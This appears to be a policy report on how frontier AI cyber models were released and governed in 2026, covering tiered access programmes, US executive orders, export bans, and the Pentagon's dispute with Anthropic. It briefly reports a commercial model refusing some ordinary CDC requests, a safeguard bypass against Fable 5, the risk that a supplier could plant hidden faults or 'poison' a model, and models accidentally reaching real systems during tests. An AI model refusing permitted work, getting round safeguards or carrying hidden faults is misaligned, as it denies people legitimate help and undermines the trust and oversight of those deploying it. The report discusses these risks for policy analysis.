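The June expansion brought in power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August, the company also set out plans to bring Mythos 5 into security tools that defenders already used (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). A hospital could then benefit from the model without applying for direct access.

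Fable 5, the public version, passes certain high-risk questions about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic keeps the data to study and shut down attempts to get past the safeguards.

Capabilities found in restricted models soon appear in generally available ones. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5.1, a restricted model from September, scored 61.7 percent on a test of cyber scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5, from a less expensive line of models, scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards off. By the autumn, then, the models available to vetted defenders and to other customers differed mostly in their safeguards rather than their underlying ability.

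### How OpenAI released its cyber models

OpenAI relied on graded permissions from the start. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). By May its Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three levels of access, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Version | Who can use it | Security work it supports |
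|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General programming, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, analysing malware, writing detection rules, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group, including defenders of critical infrastructure, under stricter checks | Authorised penetration testing |

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a flaw that was already public. The ordinary model refused to write a demonstration exploit, while the Trusted Access version wrote one for testing in a controlled setting. The Trusted Access version refused to try the exploit on a live system, but GPT-5.5-Cyber would. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, because it had trained the model mainly to refuse fewer requests.

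Even at the second level, the safeguards block requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. OpenAI says widening access further depends on knowing who the user is, which system they are targeting and whether the owner has agreed. Identity checks establish only who the user is. The owner's permission is the hardest to verify because it is usually given in a contract between two other companies.

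### The executive order of 2 June

The US government wanted to see such models before their release. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that gave the government 90 days to review them, but he rejected it at the last moment after talking to his former AI adviser David Sacks. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, the order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the review period to 30 days.

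The law firm Ropes & Gray has analysed the order clause by clause. The process for a new model would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Agencies led by the NSA measure the model's cyber capabilities with classified tests. The NSA's director decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting CISA's director and two White House officials.
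3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen important systems.
5. The developer releases the model more widely, on a date that the order does not set.

The government has the 30 days to examine the model before the trusted partners get it, so the partners can't use that time to patch their systems. If the model leads open-weight ones by four to seven months, a full review takes a seventh to a quarter of that lead. The agencies can fix their own systems during the review, but a power company has to wait until it ends.

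The order also calls for a clearinghouse, based in the Treasury, to coordinate finding, confirming and fixing vulnerabilities. Companies would join voluntarily. The clearinghouse could keep them from separately reporting the same flaw to one overworked maintainer. Ropes & Gray warns that a court could later demand the information companies share, which may discourage some from joining.

The early reviews are also voluntary. Under the order, its section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government can still use powers from other laws, and did so within two weeks.

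### What was in place by December

The White House met its August deadline for writing the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) points out that the order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework itself. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

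| Part of the order | What has become public |
|---|---|
| Classified tests and threshold | The government shares the threshold only with developers and researchers it considers appropriate |
| Voluntary framework | Complete since early August, but unpublished in mid-October |
| Early access of up to 30 days | The detailed terms on confidentiality and security are in the unpublished framework |
| Trusted partners | No public list, and no public rule on whether allied governments qualify |
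| Vulnerability clearinghouse | The order requires it, but its progress is unclear |

If the government published the threshold, attackers might learn which skills it fears most, and a developer could train a model to score just below it. But because the threshold is secret, a company can't tell in advance whether its model will exceed it. Foreign developers have a further reason to stay away, since taking part means handing an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

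Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the framework would also exempt lower-cost open models. The exemption would spare small developers a burden, and a voluntary American review would have had little influence over Chinese companies anyway. But these models are the other main source that the NCSC blamed for the rise in attacks.

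### Export rules in the United States and China

The ban on foreign users that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control. The government issued it on 12 June, ten days after the executive order and three days after Fable 5's release, and it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the reason to be that someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

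Anthropic conceded that no developer can currently block every such bypass. It aims to make each one narrow or hard to find, and to catch successful attempts quickly. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a bypass that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. The government has not published the directive, so outsiders have only one side of this argument. The Commerce Department withdrew the ban on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

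On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government had approved a wide release by 8 July. On the day OpenAI announced the limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached a similar conclusion.

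Neither company needed a formal licence, and OpenAI could in principle have refused. But an official request is hard to refuse for a company whose rival has just lost its best products for 18 days. Two of the critics, Anthropic and the Center for American Progress, accept that the government may need the power to block or restrict a dangerous model, but they want a law with clear procedures. The Center for American Progress also wants courts to be able to review such decisions.

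China is trying to control the AI technology that leaves the country. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

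The American directive cut off users by nationality, including those using the model through an API, whereas the Chinese draft leaves API access open. The draft would therefore do little about attackers who use Chinese models today, because they can keep the weights they have downloaded or send requests to the provider. It might slow them later if licensing delays the release of stronger open-weight models, but American defenders who run those models would have to wait too.

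### Who gains from restricted access

Anthropic argues that restricting access gives defenders time. In June, the company expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. By then, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

How much a lead over attackers helps depends on how fast software makers can fix flaws. Suppose they can confirm and patch 1,500 of those 10,000 flaws a month. With a four-month lead, they would fix 6,000 and leave 4,000 open when attackers catch up. With a seven-month lead, they could fix them all. If they worked twice as fast, they could do so in less than four months. Anthropic regards confirming, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck, so giving a model to more people who only look for flaws may just add to the backlog.

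The restrictions also affect who can compete. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they help choose which security companies get the best tools. The security vendors Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's first partners, and a start-up without access would struggle to match what they could offer. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government's rules also favor large companies, because most open-source developers haven't read them and the large companies have.

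The order and the company programmes include measures to help smaller organisations. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity services, including covered frontier models. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups when Glasswing launched and later offered grants for patching. But Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced tools, and Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June.

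Admitting more organisations gives intruders more ways to reach a restricted model. If each organisation has a 1 percent chance per year of having its access stolen, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 39 percent with 50 organisations and 87 percent with 200. Anthropic has already seen criminals look for restricted models through AI vendors, testers and trusted-access programmes. Stolen access does less damage than stolen weights because the provider can cut it off. The risk is therefore more a reason to monitor access closely than to keep the group tiny.

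Independent researchers are in the weakest position to get access. Someone who looks for flaws in their spare time may have no employer to vouch for them and no contract proving the work is authorised. If the provider turns them down, they can still use an open-weight model, as many attackers do. The restriction then deprives defenders of some of their best volunteers without hindering those attackers.

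## AI in military and intelligence systems

Armed forces and intelligence agencies want the most capable models too, but they keep their secrets on classified networks that have no connection to the internet. An analyst can't send a secret report to a company's API, so the model has to run on the classified network, where someone other than the developer operates a copy of it.

### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

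The most detailed public account of this process comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Most of the technical details come from a sworn statement by an Anthropic executive, which the government did not rebut. A model like Claude Gov gets into service roughly as follows:

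1. The government vets the company. Anthropic got its Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.
2. Officials approve the cloud service that will host the model. In June 2025 they gave Claude the highest approvals for unclassified and controlled information. Secret material requires further approval.
3. The developer gives a copy of the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. The copy enters the isolated network on physical media or through a one-way link such as a data diode.
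4. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the copy with prompts that resemble real tasks. They compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline.
5. Administrators decide who may use the model and which files it may read.
6. Software records how people use it. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic sees neither the prompts nor the scores.

The working copy of the weights therefore sits on systems that Anthropic can't reach. The company can't change the model or switch it off.

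The slow vetting in the first step doesn't have to be repeated for every model, but testing does, because developers can't patch a model like Claude as they would ordinary software and have to train a new one to replace it. If testing takes three months, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the public will have models that can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long by the time it ends.

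Isolation keeps out most intruders, but it can't stop a fault that someone planted before delivery, because the fault arrives with the approved copy. A model that can search every file on a network might summarise a document for someone who isn't cleared to read it, so it should have only the access rights of the person asking. The usage records also need protection because they show what an agency is trying to find out.

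### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber-operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about using Claude on the military platform GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

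Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides which lawful operations the military carries out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that its terms amounted to an "operational veto". He said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

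On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March.

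In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know that a tool will work when they need it, but Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract. The company could not enforce them technically or see whether the Pentagon was complying, so it could not have stopped Claude in the middle of an operation.

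The government's argument changed during the case. In mid-March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and the government came to rely on the danger that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. That danger is real, because testers can't find every hidden fault in a model, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

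The Pentagon's actions fit poorly with that distrust. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
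|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which began in the 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government had punished the company for its public criticism, and the law did not fit the facts | The Pentagon had enough evidence of a security risk |

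Congress wrote Section 3252 to keep sabotaged equipment out of national security systems. It covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that an open disagreement about contract terms is not sabotage. The law also requires the secretary to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any such measures. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

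The appeals judges in Washington were more willing to defer to the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Katsas later wrote the majority opinion, which found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Unpredictability is a good reason to test AI models thoroughly, but a weak reason to exclude one company and buy similar models from its rivals.

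The September ruling means the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain even though Anthropic won in California. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling threatens all defence contractors (Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026)).

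The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

A win may come too late to restore Claude's place on classified networks. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the move was nearly complete. The case now matters more to other contractors, who need to know what they risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

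### What the June memorandum requires

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were under way, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. NSPM-11 directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models faster and to buy them from several suppliers. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

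Most of the detail was left to later documents, which were due 90 or 120 days after the signing.

| Due in 2026 | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Rules for governing AI in national security systems |
| 3 September | A revised directive on autonomous weapons |
| 3 September | A classified annex |
| 3 September | A plan for computing power, including high-security AI facilities and an AI test range |
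| 3 October | Faster purchasing of advanced models from several suppliers |
| 3 October | Partnerships with companies to protect their models, including against distillation |
| 3 October | Baseline security practices and standard methods of testing |
| 3 October | Exchanges through which agencies can share data and models |

The high-security facilities could run models too sensitive for an ordinary data centre, and the test range would let agencies try models on national security tasks. Both projects depend on funding, and the memorandum does not specify a security level for the facilities, such as RAND's SL5. The NSA's AI Security Center would help run the partnerships. Agencies could share intelligence about attackers with companies, test the companies' systems by attacking them, help vet their staff and improve the security of their data centres. Nevo proposed much of this in 2025, although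 these partnerships would include only willing companies.

Using several AI suppliers protects the military if one of them fails or withdraws, but it also means more models to test and more sets of weights to guard. Suppose four companies each release a new model every three months, and one team needs six weeks to test each model. Testing all 16 models a year would keep nearly two teams busy full time.

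A companion memorandum, NSPM-12, covers the security of the systems these models run on. It authorizes the NSA's director to issue emergency directives across the government. It also requires civilian agencies with national security systems to meet standards comparable to the military's, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*.

There is no reliable public account of how many NSPM-11 tasks agencies finished on time. Some results may never become public because the annex is secret and White House officials review the security practices and testing methods before any publication. The most visible progress is in the use of several suppliers. In September, officials described early deployments of leading models adapted for military use. But the Pentagon had already begun replacing Claude before Trump signed the memorandum, so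 not all of this progress is due to the memorandum.

### Who can switch off a military model

One clause of NSPM-11 addresses the fear behind the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also ensure that no one can "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through contracts or by other means.

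The clause changes little for an isolated copy of a model, because the developer has no connection through which to interfere. In June 2026, for example, the NSA kept using Mythos on classified networks after the export order led Anthropic to disable its newest models elsewhere.

The clause matters more for models that agencies use through an API, because the provider controls those models. A contract can forbid the provider from interfering, but the provider would still be able to. An agency would probably need its own copy of the model to meet the clause fully.

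It is unclear how the clause applies to refusals that a developer has trained into the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. If such refusals count as preventing use, agencies may have to demand versions with fewer safeguards, which would be more dangerous if stolen.

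The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company can't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it has safety concerns. This restriction is reasonable in the middle of an operation, when losing the model could lead to deaths. But the developer is often the first to learn that a model is faulty, because it sees the problems its other customers have.

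In a hypothetical example, analysts ask a model 50,000 questions a day, and the developer discovers that it gives a dangerously wrong answer to one in 10,000, or five a day. If testing and installing a replacement takes 60 days, the analysts will receive 300 dangerous answers in that time. Switching the model off would prevent those but would also deprive the analysts of three million answers, nearly all of them useful.

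Whether the military should keep using a faulty model depends on how people use its answers. Keeping it may be sensible if it drafts summaries that an expert checks, and reckless if it helps choose targets. The developer understands the fault, which the military may not, but can't see how the military uses the model. It therefore makes sense for the government to have the power to shut the model off, provided that developers have to report serious faults and someone in government has to act on the reports.

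NSPM-11 includes neither duty. It defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and repairing faults, but never uses the term in its instructions. The security practices due in October could fill this gap. Agencies can also prepare by keeping the previous approved version of a model installed, so they can return to it within hours. A second supplier's model is a better backup if the older version has the same fault.

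### The September accord, defence law and British practice

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the audits are to be independent and that the accord includes protections against unintended access to systems. These protections are a sensible priority, since several companies' models accidentally reached real systems during tests over the summer. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

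The White House released an executive order on the same day as the accord. The security commitments reported in the press come from the accord, while the order's best-known instruction to agencies was to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "police yourselves". Independent audits could still produce better evidence about security than companies' own statements, especially if auditors publish their findings.

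Congress can set firmer rules through defence legislation, as it did with Section 3252. Another measure concerns the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which NSPM-11 orders the Pentagon to revise. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, the measure requires the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive, describing the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it will last. These notices would help Congress notice exceptions to the directive, but not a change that weakened the directive itself.

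Britain has made more of its policy public. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for military AI and a commitment to human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, requires each part of the ministry to have a senior officer responsible for AI. Britain can also test leading models itself, through AISI.

But Britain depends on American companies for many of the best models, so a clause like the one in NSPM-11 would protect it less. A British contract can bind an American supplier, but it can't override an American export order like the one in June, which covered all foreign nationals. An isolated copy on a British network would keep running after such an order, though the supplier might not be allowed to replace it with a newer model.

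### Civil liberties

Civil-liberties groups criticize NSPM-11 mainly for what it removed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the American privacy group EPIC, explains that a framework published with Biden's memorandum banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC objects that the new memorandum has no such framework and gives agencies little guidance on protecting people's rights.

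The administration argues that existing law and the chain of command provide the protection. NSPM-11 forbids agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or embedding ideological bias, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as a way to adopt AI quickly while keeping "clear lines of accountability". The memorandum also attributes slow adoption to "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. Detailed lists of banned uses can go out of date, and a named commander may be easier to hold to account than a committee.

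This answer works less well where the law is unclear or incomplete, which is the problem Anthropic raised about surveillance. For example, if agencies may lawfully collect many separate pieces of information about someone, a model could combine them into a detailed picture of that person's life. A ban on unlawful surveillance may not prevent this, and it is hard to hold a commander responsible when no rule prohibits it.

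The governance rules due on 3 September could meet much of EPIC's objection. Under NSPM-11, they should match the rules for civilian agencies as closely as possible, but only "to the extent appropriate". If they require extra checks before high-impact uses, the practical difference from Biden's framework may be small. People outside government will have no way to know this if the rules stay secret.
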